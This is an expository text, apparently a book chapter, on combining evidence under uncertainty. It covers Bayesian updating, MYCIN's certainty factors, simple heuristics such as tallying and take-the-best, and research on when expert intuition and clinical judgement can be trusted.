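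Before anyone knows whether the builder will answer, a bookmaker offers the man two deals at prices the man considers fair. In the first, the bookmaker pays him 75p for a ticket that pays £1 if the job is late, and the sale is cancelled if the builder answers. In the second, the man pays 2p for a ticket that pays 5p if the builder goes quiet. If the builder answers, the man loses 2p. If the builder goes quiet, the man is willing to buy back the £1 ticket at his new price of 80p, so he loses 5p on it. He wins 5p on the other ticket, which cost him 2p, so he again loses 2p overall.

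As with other Dutch books, he can avoid the loss by refusing one of the bets. The example still shows that he is inconsistent, because he has changed his mind by more than he himself thought the silence would justify. Many defenders of inference to the best explanation, including the philosopher Peter Lipton, therefore don't give a claim extra probability for explaining the evidence well. They say that people estimate a claim's prior and likelihood ratio by asking how well it would explain the evidence, and couldn't estimate them otherwise. On this view, adding five points afterwards counts the quality of the explanation twice.

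The philosopher Igor Douven defends the bonus itself. He and Jonah Schupbach reported evidence in 2015 that people do give one. They showed 26 people two urns, one with 30 black and 10 white balls and the other with 15 black and 25 white. The experimenter tossed a coin to choose an urn and drew ten balls from it without putting them back. After each draw, the participants rated how well each urn explained the balls so far and gave a probability that the balls came from the mostly black urn. A first black ball, for example, is twice as probable from that urn, so it should raise the probability from 50% to 67%. Douven and Schupbach found that they could predict people's answers better if they used the ratings as well as the correct probabilities.

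This is a small study, and asking people to rate explanations just before asking for a probability may have encouraged them to connect the two. The study also doesn't show that the habit is a good one. To test that, Douven simulated reasoners estimating how biased a coin was from a series of tosses. Some followed Bayes' rule, and others gave a small bonus after each toss to the bias that best explained the tosses so far. On average, those who gave the bonus took fewer tosses to become highly confident in the true bias.

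The bonus would also make them confident sooner in a false hypothesis, so the result is less surprising than it sounds. Suppose the leading candidate starts at 50%, and after each toss the reasoner adds 0.1 to its probability and rescales the total to 1. If it stays in the lead for 17 tosses, the bonuses alone bring it to 90%, even if the tosses don't favour it. A Bayesian's confidence is also better calibrated. If the coins come in the proportions that the prior assumes, no other way of updating has a lower expected Brier score. Douven's simulations do show that a person might want more than accuracy on average. A doctor treating a fast-moving infection may do better to back the leading diagnosis early and sometimes be wrong than to wait for a well-calibrated answer. But the doctor can get the same benefit by lowering the threshold for starting treatment, without inflating any probability.

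## Combining several clues with simple rules

A doctor who suspects an infection usually has several findings to weigh. Ideally, she would know how often each combination occurs with each disease, but there are too many combinations for anyone to have counted most of them, so she has to judge each finding separately and then combine the judgements.

Bayes' rule combines clues by multiplying their likelihood ratios, provided each ratio takes into account the clues already considered. Many people find such ratios hard to estimate, so computer scientists and psychologists have proposed simpler rules. Some use one rough number per clue, and others use only a judgment of which hypothesis each clue favors.

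### MYCIN's certainty factors

In the mid-1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a computer program that diagnosed blood infections and meningitis and recommended antibiotics. It used rules that the researchers had worked out with specialists. One rule pointed to streptococcus if the bacteria had a certain shape, reaction to staining and growth pattern.

According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by members of the MYCIN team, the specialists said that a finding "suggests" a conclusion or "lends credence to" it. The team first planned to express this support as probabilities and combine them by Bayes' rule. But Bayesian diagnosis programs of the time assumed that each patient had exactly one of the listed diseases and that the findings were independent once the disease was known, which was often untrue. Bayes' rule also requires at least two estimates for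 each of MYCIN's rules, and some of the team preferred to ask the specialists for only one.

Another obstacle was that specialists did not accept their ratings as probabilities. Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan, who published MYCIN's method in 1975, described an expert who rated the evidence for streptococcus at 0.7. If that were a probability, the same findings would imply a 0.3 probability that the organism was something else. The expert objected that the findings supported streptococcus and were not evidence against it at all.

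The expert had a point, because the 0.7 measured how much the findings strengthened the case for streptococcus, not how probable streptococcus was given those findings. Findings can support a conclusion that is still improbable, as with the shoe marks in T's case.

Shortliffe and Buchanan therefore gave each rule a *certainty factor*, a number from −1 to 1 that describes how much a finding changes belief in a conclusion. A factor of 1 means that the finding proves the conclusion, −1 means that it disproves it, and 0 means that it makes no difference. If two findings support the same conclusion with factors *x* and *y*, their combined factor is

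*x* + *y* − *xy*

Each factor covers a fraction of the remaining distance to certainty. A factor of 0.6 covers 60% of the distance, and a factor of 0.5 then covers half of the remaining 40%, for a total of 0.8. The order of the findings doesn't matter, and the total can't exceed 1.

### Certainty factors as likelihood ratios

Shortliffe and Buchanan also defined the factors in terms of probabilities. A supporting factor measured what fraction of the gap between the prior and 100% the finding closed, and an opposing factor measured what fraction of the prior it removed. In 1986 David Heckerman showed in *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* that this definition makes the final probability depend on the order of the evidence. Suppose a diagnosis starts at 40%. A supporting factor of 0.7 raises it to 82%, and an opposing factor of 0.5 then halves it to 41%. If the opposing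 finding comes first, the probability falls to 20% and then rises to 76%.

Heckerman kept the combining rule and looked for a definition that fits it. Several kinds of factor behave sensibly, and one of them reproduces MYCIN's rule exactly. For a finding that supports the conclusion, it is

factor = 1 − 1/LR

where LR is the likelihood ratio. To see why this works, notice that *x* + *y* − *xy* equals 1 − (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*). If *x* is 1 − 1/LR₁ and *y* is 1 − 1/LR₂, the combined factor is

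1 − 1/(LR₁ × LR₂)

Combining the factors is therefore the same as multiplying the likelihood ratios. For example, factors of 0.6 and 0.5 correspond to ratios of 2.5 and 2, which multiply to 5, and that corresponds to a factor of 0.8.

For a finding that counts against the conclusion, the factor is LR − 1, so a ratio of 0.5 gives −0.5. MYCIN originally combined the support and the opposition separately and then subtracted the opposition from the support, which caused mistakes. Eight or nine supporting rules with factors between 0.4 and 0.8 could bring the support to about 0.999, and a single opposing factor of 0.8 then cut it to 0.199. The program ignored conclusions below 0.2, so it could drop a diagnosis that had overwhelming support.

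In about 1977 a member of the team, Bill van Melle, changed the rule for conflicting evidence to

(*x* + *y*) / (1 − the smaller of |*x*| and |*y*|)

Van Melle's revised rule gives 0.995 in the same case. Multiplying the likelihood ratios leads to the same value, since 1,000 × 1/5 = 200 and 1 − 1/200 = 0.995. He made the change to stop the program's mistakes, but it also made the rule agree with Bayes' rule for independent findings.

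The connection with likelihood ratios suggests a better way to ask experts for the numbers. MYCIN's developers sometimes asked how strongly an expert believed a conclusion given a finding, which prompts the expert to give a probability, and sometimes how strongly the finding confirmed the conclusion, which prompts a measure of change. Heckerman proposed asking the expert to assume the conclusion has a 50% probability before the finding and to estimate its probability afterward. If the answer is 71%, the odds have risen from 1:1 to about 2.5:1, so the likelihood ratio is about 2.5 and the certainty factor is about 0.6.

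MYCIN's factors also included things that a likelihood ratio leaves out. The rule for burned patients gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, a bacterium that often causes fatal infections and resists common antibiotics, because missing it would be dangerous. That danger belongs in the decision threshold instead. A factor of 0.2 could also mean that the evidence was weak or that the expert doubted the rule.

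### Testing MYCIN

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, compared the program with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who didn't know MYCIN's methods chose the cases. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each recommended treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers also included the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the recommendations, without knowing who had made them or that one set came from a computer.

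The raters found 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five Stanford specialists, 62.5% for the best of them, and 30% for the student. MYCIN never failed to cover a treatable infection, while the student failed to in three cases.

With only ten cases, MYCIN's lead over the best specialist is too small to mean anything, but the program clearly performed at about the specialists' level. This result doesn't show how much the certainty factors contributed. Yu and colleagues also attributed the program's performance to its detailed, up-to-date knowledge and to its never overlooking a rare disease.

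In a separate experiment in 1979, Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper tested the factors more directly by rounding each one to a coarser scale and running the same ten cases.

| Sizes a factor could have | Cases with the same list of organisms | Cases with the same treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 7 | 10 |
| 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 8 | 9 |
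| 0, 0.33, 0.67, 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 | 7 |

The experts had given many rules a factor of about 0.8 or 0.2. On the coarsest scale, 0.8 rounds to 1 and 0.2 rounds to 0, so the program would have treated many strong clues as proof and ignored many weak ones. Even then, seven of the ten patients would have received the same drugs.

Clancey and his colleagues attributed this partly to the structure of the rules. Chains of inference were short, and a single rule settled most conclusions, so the program seldom had to combine factors. One antibiotic can also kill many different organisms, so the program could be wrong about the organism and still choose the right drug. Similarly, in the builder example, a wide range of probabilities led the family to the same choice when the flat cost £300. Rounding would do more harm where a small change in probability could change the decision.

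Doyle (1983), in *Methodological Simplicity in Expert System Construction*, reports that most other programs also performed equally well after their numbers were changed by up to about 30%. Experts readily supplied rules but tried to avoid attaching numbers to them, and might give different figures when asked the same question twice. Doyle suggested using rules of the form "usually, if A, then C" with a list of exceptions. In Doyle's view, an expert who gives a rule a strength of only 0.3 must know of many exceptions, and writing them down is more useful than the number. This works well when the expert can name the exceptions, but Doyle accepted that some uncertainty comes from measurements and can't always be broken down into exceptions.

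### Counting clues and following the best one

If rough estimates of each clue's strength work almost as well as precise ones, a person might not need to estimate strength at all. *Tallying* means counting the clues on each side and choosing the side with more. In 1979, the psychologist Robyn Dawes recommended a version in which a person uses general knowledge to decide which side each clue supports, then gives every clue the same weight.

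*Take-the-best*, which the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein described in 1996, uses even less information. It ranks the clues by *validity*, the share of past comparisons in which a clue picked the right option, counting only those in which it favoured one. The person starts with the most valid clue, moves down the list until a clue favours one option, chooses that option and ignores the remaining clues.

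Suppose someone has to guess which of two houses sold for more. House A has more living space, while house B has more bedrooms and a larger garage. Tallying favors B, by two clues to one. Take-the-best favors A if living space is the most valid of the three clues.

If the options start out equally probable and the clues are independent, likelihood ratios show when each rule gives the right answer. Tallying is correct if the clues are equally strong. For example, if each clue has a ratio of 2, four clues in favour and two against give 2⁴/2², which is 4 to 1 in favour. Take-the-best is correct if each clue is stronger than all the clues below it combined. With ratios of 10, 3 and 2, the two weaker clues multiply to 6, so they can't outweigh the strongest, but they could if its ratio were 4.

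The even start matters because neither rule includes a prior. Suppose a disease affects 1% of patients, and a patient has four clues for it and two against, each with a ratio of 2. The odds rise from 1:99 to 4:99, so the patient has only about a 4% chance of having the disease, even though the tally favours that diagnosis. Both rules work best for questions like the one about the houses, where there is no reason beforehand to favour either option.

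### Why ignoring weights can help

The usual full-information alternative is *linear regression*, a statistical method that weights each clue to fit past cases as closely as possible. The weights allow for the strength of each clue and the overlap between clues. Researchers have often found that simple rules, which ignore both, predict new cases better than regression does.

Regression has to estimate a weight for each clue, and with few cases the estimates are poor. Suppose a clue is right 70% of the time and someone has seen it used ten times. There is a 15% chance that it was right five times or fewer, which would make it look worthless, and a 15% chance that it was right nine or ten times, which would make it look almost infallible. Its true likelihood ratio is 70/30, or 2.3, but the person's estimate could easily be 1 or 9. Giving every clue the same weight avoids these errors but ignores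 real differences between clues, which matters less if the clues are similar in strength.

Regression also has to estimate how the clues overlap. Ten clues form 45 pairs, and twenty cases are far too few to measure the overlap in each pair. The method then fits chance patterns in the small sample, which statisticians call *overfitting*.

*Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (Parpart, Jones and Love, 2018) illustrates this with the sale prices of 22 houses, which form 231 pairs. The rules could use ten clues, including living space, fireplaces and the age of the house. The researchers repeatedly chose some pairs at random for learning and tested the rules on the rest. Take-the-best did better than regression after learning from 20 pairs, but worse after learning from 100.

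This data set suited take-the-best, because the best clue had a validity of 1.00 and the next 0.99. The test may also have overstated regression's accuracy in the larger sample, because the researchers divided up pairs rather than houses, and a method that had seen 100 pairs had almost certainly seen every house before. We should still expect the general pattern, since a larger sample reduces the errors in the weights but does not help a rule that ignores them.

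### Simple rules as extreme priors

Parpart and colleagues argue that ignoring information is never better than using it properly, even when equal weights outperform regression. In their analysis, regression does poorly on small samples because it has no prior and so fits accidental patterns too closely. Tallying, which gives every clue equal weight, is at the opposite extreme, as if its prior were so strong that no data could change it.

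To show this for tallying, they started from *ridge regression*, which chooses the clue weights *w* that minimise

(sum of squared errors) + θ × (sum of squared weights)

The second term penalises large weights, which is mathematically equivalent to Bayesian updating from a bell-shaped prior for each weight, centred on zero. A larger θ makes the bell narrower and the prior stronger. Parpart and colleagues added the assumption that people already know which way each clue points, which cuts off half of each bell.

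Let η be the width of the remaining half-bell, measured as the standard deviation of the full bell. As η shrinks towards zero, every weight has to lie in a tiny range just above zero, and the data can hardly distinguish between values so close together. The updated weights then depend only on the prior, and each averages about 0.8η. A choice between two options depends only on the relative sizes of the weights, so these tiny equal weights give the same answer as a tally. As η becomes very large, the prior's only remaining effect is to rule out negative weights, and the result is otherwise ordinary regression.

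Priors of intermediate strength give compromises. Parpart and colleagues tested the whole range of strengths on 20 sets of real data that earlier researchers had used to show the advantages of simple rules. The data sets covered subjects such as house prices, mammals' sleep and school dropout rates, and had from 3 to 18 clues. The rules learned from 10, 20 or 115 comparisons. A prior of intermediate strength predicted best in all 20 data sets and at every sample size.

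Regression also beat tallying in this test, unlike in many earlier studies. Parpart and colleagues explain that in those studies the methods had to learn from the data which way each clue pointed, and regression sometimes got it wrong on small samples. In this test, they supplied the directions. This suggests that for a person with few cases, knowing the direction of each clue matters more than knowing its exact strength. In the house data, for example, one clue had a validity of only 0.31, so someone who assumed that more was better would usually have chosen wrongly when relying on that clue.

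The researchers built a second model to cover take-the-best, with a prior that clues don't overlap. As this prior becomes stronger, the model stops allowing for overlap and weights each clue by its own record. The equivalence is less complete here, because the prior only sets the weights, and the researchers had to add a rule that the model follows whichever clue gives the strongest signal. If the model instead counts the clues as votes, the same extreme prior leads to tallying. This model also did best with an intermediate prior in all 20 data sets.

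Someone who has only ten cases can't test a whole range of priors to find the best, which makes these results hard to apply in practice. How strong the prior should be depends on how much clues of this kind usually differ, just as the weight of the trade survey depended on how much builders differ. A sensible approach is to start with equal weights and change them only when the record for a clue is long enough to trust. The results are also limited because the measurements in all 20 data sets had been split at their medians, so that a house was either large or small. This removed some of the detail that a fuller method might have used to do better still.

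### When the simple rules fail

If the direction of each clue is fixed in advance, tallying gives the same answer however much data is available. Someone with plentiful data should therefore estimate the weights of the clues instead. Many everyday judgements lack the data for this, but even then, simple rules can fail badly if the clues are related to each other or some are much stronger than others.

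The most common problem is that clues overlap. Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model* gives the example of radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands of people had died after the Chernobyl nuclear accident. If each report has a factor of 0.6, MYCIN's rule combines them into 0.94, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of nearly 16. But if all three came from the same telephone interview, together they are only slightly stronger evidence than one report, which has a ratio of 2.5. Tallying has the same problem, because it counts three clues. Take-the-best avoids it by using only one clue, but it would also ignore the other two reports if they were independent.

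A good way to avoid counting the same evidence twice is to group related clues before combining them with others. In the 1980s Heckerman worked on Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing diseases of the lymph nodes. One sign of disease is an area of dead tissue. Its size and distribution are closely related, so Pathfinder's developers merged them into a single clue with four possible values, such as "extensive and focal".

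Merging clues doesn't help when a clue's meaning depends on its cause. Heckerman describes a burglar alarm that an earthquake can also set off. Under one rule, an earthquake probably means the alarm is sounding, and under another, a sounding alarm probably means a burglary. Together, the rules in this example make a radio report of an earthquake count in favor of a burglary with a factor of 0.94, equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 17. If the alarm has sounded, the report should instead lower belief in a burglary, because the earthquake explains away the alarm as the sprinkler did the wet grass. Adding a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary doesn't solve the problem, because that is true only when the alarm has sounded.

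Many weak clues can also add up to more confidence than they justify. Yu, who wrote MYCIN's meningitis rules, gave some findings factors as low as 0.05. Four of these combine to 0.19, which MYCIN would ignore, but five combine to 0.23, which it would act on. Clancey objected that nobody could judge such small clues without seeing the others. A doctor might notice that a particular combination made no sense and ask why the patient had received a certain drug, while the program would just combine the factors.

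Rules like MYCIN's can also give wrong probabilities when there are more than two possible explanations, even if the findings are independent for each disease. Suppose three diseases are equally common, and two symptoms each appear in 90% of patients with disease A, 60% with B and 10% with C. A patient has both symptoms. Multiplying the two symptom probabilities for each disease and rescaling the results to total 100%, as Bayes' rule requires, gives A 69%, B 31% and C 1%, with rounding. If we compare each disease with "not this disease" and multiply the two likelihood ratios, we get 77%, 42% and 1%, which add up to 120%. This method ignores the fact that the symptoms are related among patients without A, because that group mixes people with B, who often have both symptoms, and people with C, who rarely have either. Rescaling these figures to total 100% gives A 64%, which is too low.

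Pathfinder covered 51 diseases, and its developers tried several ways of combining evidence. When they switched to simple Bayesian multiplication without telling the expert who was testing it, he said, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!" Heckerman then formally compared three methods in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (1988). All three used the same expert's estimates of how often each feature occurs in each disease, which the expert found much easier to judge than likelihood ratios. Simple Bayes diagnosed more accurately than a method closely related to MYCIN's, a result Heckerman also reports in his later book *Probabilistic Similarity Networks*. The same expert set the standard for a correct diagnosis, and Heckerman warned against applying the result to other fields. Still, the comparison shows that how a program combines clues can matter, even though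 rounding MYCIN's factors made little difference.

Shortliffe came to share many of these criticisms. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe recommend networks that record which things directly affect others and use probability theory to work out the rest. These networks handle shared sources and competing causes correctly, but someone has to build them and estimate their probabilities. A person working without a computer can at least draw the connections and look for clues with a common origin.

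The last problem arises when one clue settles the matter. Fox (1985) gives the example of a patient whose symptoms suggest a peptic ulcer. If an endoscopy, in which a doctor looks into the stomach with a camera, then shows a clear ulcer, that finding overrides all the merely probable evidence. Tallying would count it as one vote, and three weak clues pointing elsewhere could outvote it. Take-the-best handles this case well because it checks the most reliable clue first. Someone who prefers to tally can look for conclusive evidence before counting.

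Occasionally two apparently conclusive clues contradict each other. MYCIN's formula then has no answer, because factors of 1 and −1 give zero divided by zero. Fox recommends that a program report the contradiction or examine where the clues came from, since at least one must be wrong.

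## Relying on experienced judgement

In the early 1990s, researchers studied nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they did it. By interviewing them about particular babies, the researchers identified the signs they relied on. Some of these were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings.

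The nurses could report a strong impression, but no formula or count of clues. A doctor who hears "I'm sure this baby is ill" has to decide how far to trust that impression and whether it can take the place of a probability.

### Two conditions for skilled intuition

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) retell the nurses' story. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein, also a psychologist, had studied people whose intuition worked, starting with fire commanders. The commanders usually considered only one option at a fire, not the two Klein had expected them to compare. They imagined carrying it out, changed it if they saw a flaw, and moved on to another only if they couldn't fix the flaw. Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about when to trust such people but found that they mostly agreed.

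They adopted an explanation by the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, who held that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". Something in the situation reminds the expert of a stored pattern, and the pattern supplies the answer. A nurse recognises a sick baby in much the same way that a child recognises a dog, without being able to list the features. This can work only under two conditions:

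1. The environment is regular, so that the available signs have a stable relationship to what happens next.
2. The person has had a good opportunity to learn those signs, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

A regular environment can still contain a lot of chance. A good poker player loses many hands, but the better bets win more often in the long run, so a player can learn to recognise them.

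One way to check the first condition is to ask whether useful signs could exist. A burning building probably gives some warning before it collapses, but if public information showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price. Another way is to see whether experienced people do the task better than beginners. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent years collecting experts' long-term political and economic forecasts, and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that such forecasting is impossible. That goes a little beyond the evidence, since the experts might have missed signs that they could have learned, and some people in later forecasting tournaments showed skill on questions that resolved within about a year.

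Whether the second condition is met depends on how many times the person has made this particular judgement, how soon they found out whether it was right, and whether they found out every time. An interviewer sees how the people she hired turned out but usually doesn't hear about those she rejected. The person's own actions can also spoil the feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients on a ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he infected them. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls settings like this, where people learn the wrong lesson from experience, "wicked" environments.

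### The same expert on different tasks

In a 1992 review of research on many occupations, the psychologist James Shanteau found expertise among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, chess masters, grain inspectors and insurance analysts. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly despite their experience. Predictable outcomes and good feedback were among the features that distinguished the first group's work. He also thought it was easier to become an expert on things that stay the same while you examine them.

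Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they were good at some of their tasks and bad at others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is normal. An auditor may judge accounts receivable well but signs of fraud badly. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A financial analyst may be skilled at judging whether a company will sell its products but have no skill at judging whether its shares are underpriced.

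So a job title is weak evidence that an expert's judgement is reliable, and we have to check the two conditions for each specific judgement. An expert may not notice moving from one kind of task to another, because the facts about the company or the patient are just as familiar in both.

Whether someone counts as an expert also depends on the standard of comparison. Klein's colleagues usually identify experts by reputation and results, so the best commander in a fire service qualifies. Researchers in Kahneman's tradition compare the expert's judgement with the best use anyone could make of the same information. By that standard, a psychologist could easily outperform every colleague and still fall short because a formula does better.

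### Clinicians against formulas

The American psychologist Paul Meehl made that second comparison in 1954. He reviewed about 20 studies that compared predictions by clinicians, mostly psychologists, with predictions by simple statistical formulas for the same outcomes, such as success at college or relapse. The formulas were more accurate in almost every study, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

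The best-known later review, by William Grove and colleagues in 2000, covered 136 studies, most of them in psychology and medicine. The formula was clearly better in 63, the two were about equal in 65, and the clinician was better in 8.

These reviews compare two ways of turning information about a person into a prediction, rather than experience with ignorance. They also leave out anyone who has no formula to use, because building one requires a large set of similar past cases with known outcomes. Kahneman and Klein add that conditions must not change so much that the formula goes out of date.

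They also deny that the results show clinicians to be inept. In their reading, most of the tasks offered only weak signs, and no study found clinicians missing a strong sign that the formula had used. People learn strong signs well if the feedback is good. A formula does better with weak signs because it can detect them in a large set of records and applies them the same way every time.

Consistency alone can make judgements more accurate. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality test scores whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he then found the weighted sum of scores that best reproduced that clinician's judgements, and used this formula to classify new patients. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was based on. It contained no knowledge the clinician lacked, but it weighted the scores the same way for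 every patient.

Goldberg's method is useful when frequency data are scarce because it requires many judgements but no outcomes. A lender with no records of past defaults could rate fifty imaginary applicants, work out roughly how much weight she gives to income and debts, and apply those weights to real applicants. This removes only the day-to-day variation in her judgements, so it won't correct a mistaken belief about which signs matter.

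### Suspected blood clots in the lung

Medicine is a more regular environment than most of those Meehl studied. Doctors have tested their impressions against rules many times in cases of suspected *pulmonary embolism*, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lung. An embolism can kill, but breathlessness and chest pain usually have a less serious cause. Doctors first judge how likely a clot is. If it seems unlikely, a D-dimer blood test can rule it out, and otherwise the patient has a scan.

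The first judgement can be an overall impression, which doctors call *gestalt*, or a score from a rule such as Wells or Geneva, which adds points for factors such as a fast heartbeat or recent surgery. *Clinical decision rules for excluding pulmonary embolism* (Lucassen, Geersing and colleagues, 2011) pooled 52 studies with 55,268 patients. The likelihood ratios in the last two columns are calculated from its figures.

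| Method | Clots it flagged | Clot-free patients it cleared | Ratio if flagged | Ratio if cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impression | 85% | 51% | 1.7 | 0.29 |
| Wells, cleared below 2 points | 84% | 58% | 2.0 | 0.28 |
| Wells, cleared at 4 points or fewer | 60% | 80% | 3.0 | 0.50 |
| Geneva | 84% | 50% | 1.7 | 0.32 |
| Revised Geneva | 91% | 37% | 1.4 | 0.24 |

Lucassen and colleagues found that both impressions and rules could safely exclude a clot when combined with a sensitive D-dimer test. They recommended rules because impressions cleared fewer of the patients without clots. The Centre for Reviews and Dissemination at the University of York judged this recommendation too strong for the evidence, and the table supports the criticism. Neither Geneva score cleared more of these patients than doctors' impressions did. Impressions cleared 51%, with a confidence interval of 39%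 to 63%, which includes the Wells score's 58%.

The comparison between judgement and the Wells score is also less clear-cut than it looks, because the score includes the doctor's impression. It gives three points if the doctor thinks a clot is at least as likely as any other diagnosis. In the two-category version, a patient with four points or fewer is classed as unlikely to have a clot.

Comparisons of clinical judgement with prediction rules are fairer when both are applied to the same patients. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, found 31 studies that did this, covering 13 conditions and 46 comparisons. In 36 comparisons, the rule and the clinicians missed a similar proportion of cases. No rule both missed a smaller proportion and cleared more patients. In the largest direct test of the Wells score, with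 7,940 emergency patients, doctors judged that 68% had less than a 15% chance of a clot, and 3.1% of those had one. The Wells score cleared 69%, of whom 3.2% had a clot. In another study, with 1,038 patients, doctors' impressions did better. The doctors classed 43% as low risk, of whom 7.6% had a clot, while the Wells score cleared 47%, of whom 12.6% had a clot.

Sanders and colleagues think that most of the differences came from where each method drew the line between "probably not" and "possibly". They also found that 27 of the 31 studies had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. Doctors usually had to fill in a form listing the relevant signs before giving their opinion, which may have made them more careful than usual.

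A Swedish study reached the opposite conclusion. *Comparing ‘clinical hunch’ against clinical decision support systems* (Medson, Yu and colleagues, 2022) looked back at 1,566 emergency patients who had been scanned for clots. Scans ordered on a "clinical hunch" found a clot in 15% of cases, compared with 18% to 26% for scans that four rules would have recommended. But it counted a scan as a hunch if the notes mentioned no rule and the patient had no D-dimer blood test, while three of the four rules used that test. The study also left out every patient whose doctor had a hunch that there was no clot and ordered no scan.

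These results look better for clinicians than Grove's do. This is probably partly because Grove's review included outcomes such as job turnover and suicide attempts, for which the signs are weak. The rules in the newer review were also tested on different patients from those used to develop them, and rules are usually less accurate on new patients. And no rule can be used until somebody suspects a clot. In *I Can't Find Anything Wrong*, a study of interviews with 28 family physicians, the suspicion came partly from a gut feeling that something was seriously wrong, and none of the physicians used a rule to reach it.

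### What 553 practitioners thought the chances were

The pulmonary embolism studies mostly tested whether doctors could sort patients into groups. In *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) asked 553 American doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to estimate probabilities. The practitioners read four short descriptions of patients and estimated the chance of disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. A panel of physicians worked out the correct probabilities from published research. The table gives the median estimate, with the range from the research in brackets.

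| Patient | Before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman of 35 with cough and fever: pneumonia | 80% (25–42%) | 95% (46–65%) | 50% (10–19%) |
| Woman of 45 at a routine visit: breast cancer | 5% (0.2–0.3%) | 50% (3–9%) | 5% (under 0.05%) |
| Woman of 43 with unusual chest pain: poor blood supply to the heart | 10% (1–4.4%) | 70% (2–11%) | 5% (0.4–2.5%) |
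| Man of 65 with foul-smelling urine but no other symptoms: urinary infection | 20% (0–1%) | 80% (0–8.3%) | 5% (0–0.1%) |

Every median estimate was too high, usually by a wide margin. Morgan and colleagues then calculated the likelihood ratio implied by each person's answers. For the urine test, the median ratios were 9.0 for a positive result and 0.1 for a negative one, both of which are correct. The practitioners had learned how much the test should change their minds, but their prior was too high. A ratio of 9 raises the true prior of 1% to 8.3%, whereas it raises their prior of 20% to 69%.

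They judged other tests badly. Their median ratio for a positive exercise stress test was 21, although research puts it below 3. Their median ratio for a negative mammogram was 1, which would mean the result is no evidence. A separate question, which didn't describe a patient, concerned a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that catches every case but gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. Asked for the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease, they gave a median answer of 95%. The correct answer is about 2%, because among 1,000 people there will be one true positive and about 50 false ones.

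The participants were fairly inexperienced, with a median of three years in practice, and many worked in teaching hospitals, where patients tend to be sicker. But fully trained doctors did only a little better than trainees on some questions and slightly worse on pneumonia. Participants also had to give a number before each test, which one of them said "isn't how you do medicine".

That remark suggests an explanation that fits Kahneman and Klein's second condition. Doctors find out whether their patients recover, but they rarely find out what share of the patients they thought had pneumonia actually had it. Recovery doesn't confirm the diagnosis, because a patient who gets antibiotics for a viral cough also recovers. A doctor can therefore learn what to do from years of practice without learning how likely a patient is to have pneumonia.

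### Choosing, ranking and estimating

Experience can teach a person to make the right choice, to rank cases correctly from more to less likely, or to estimate probabilities correctly, and a person can do the first two without the third. Suppose a doctor's estimates of risk are always double the true risk. She would estimate 8%, 14% and 60% for three patients whose real chances are 4%, 7% and 30%. Her ranking is correct, and if a scan is worthwhile above 15%, she also makes the right choice for all three. She would choose wrongly only for patients whose real chance is between 7.5% and 15%.

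Her error does harm when someone uses the number for something else. Suppose the third patient has another test, and the result has a likelihood ratio of 0.1. That result should lower the chance from 30% to 4%, but she will lower her estimate from 60% to 13%. If treatment is worthwhile above 10%, she will treat a patient she should send home.

The survey contains an example of each outcome. After a positive chest X-ray, 99.6% of the practitioners would have given antibiotics. They thought pneumonia was 95% likely when the actual figure was about 50%, but their choice was reasonable because doctors often rightly give antibiotics when the chance of infection is only moderate. After a positive urine culture, 71% would have given antibiotics, although the actual chance of infection was at most 8.3%. This error could lead to unnecessary treatment.

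The best evidence about ranking comes from *Accuracy of physicians' intuitive risk estimation* (van Maanen, Martens and colleagues, 2023), which combined individual records of 20,770 patients from 16 studies of suspected pulmonary embolism. Doctors had noted whether they thought a clot was the most likely diagnosis. A clot was present in 28.8% of the patients for whom they said yes and 9.1% of the others, so their impressions separated patients well, both for men and women and in different health care settings. The doctors may have been right to call a clot the most likely diagnosis in the first group, since a diagnosis with a 29% chance can be the most likely of several. But a patient who hears "a clot is the most likely explanation" would probably imagine a much higher chance.

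*Diagnostic values of chest pain history, ECG, troponin and clinical gestalt* reports a likelihood ratio of 29 when emergency doctors' overall impression of a patient with chest pain suggested a heart attack or a closely related condition, and 0.01 when it suggested otherwise. These ratios are very strong, but the study was small, so the margins of error are wide. Doctors who strongly suspected one of these conditions still seemed to overestimate the probability of one.

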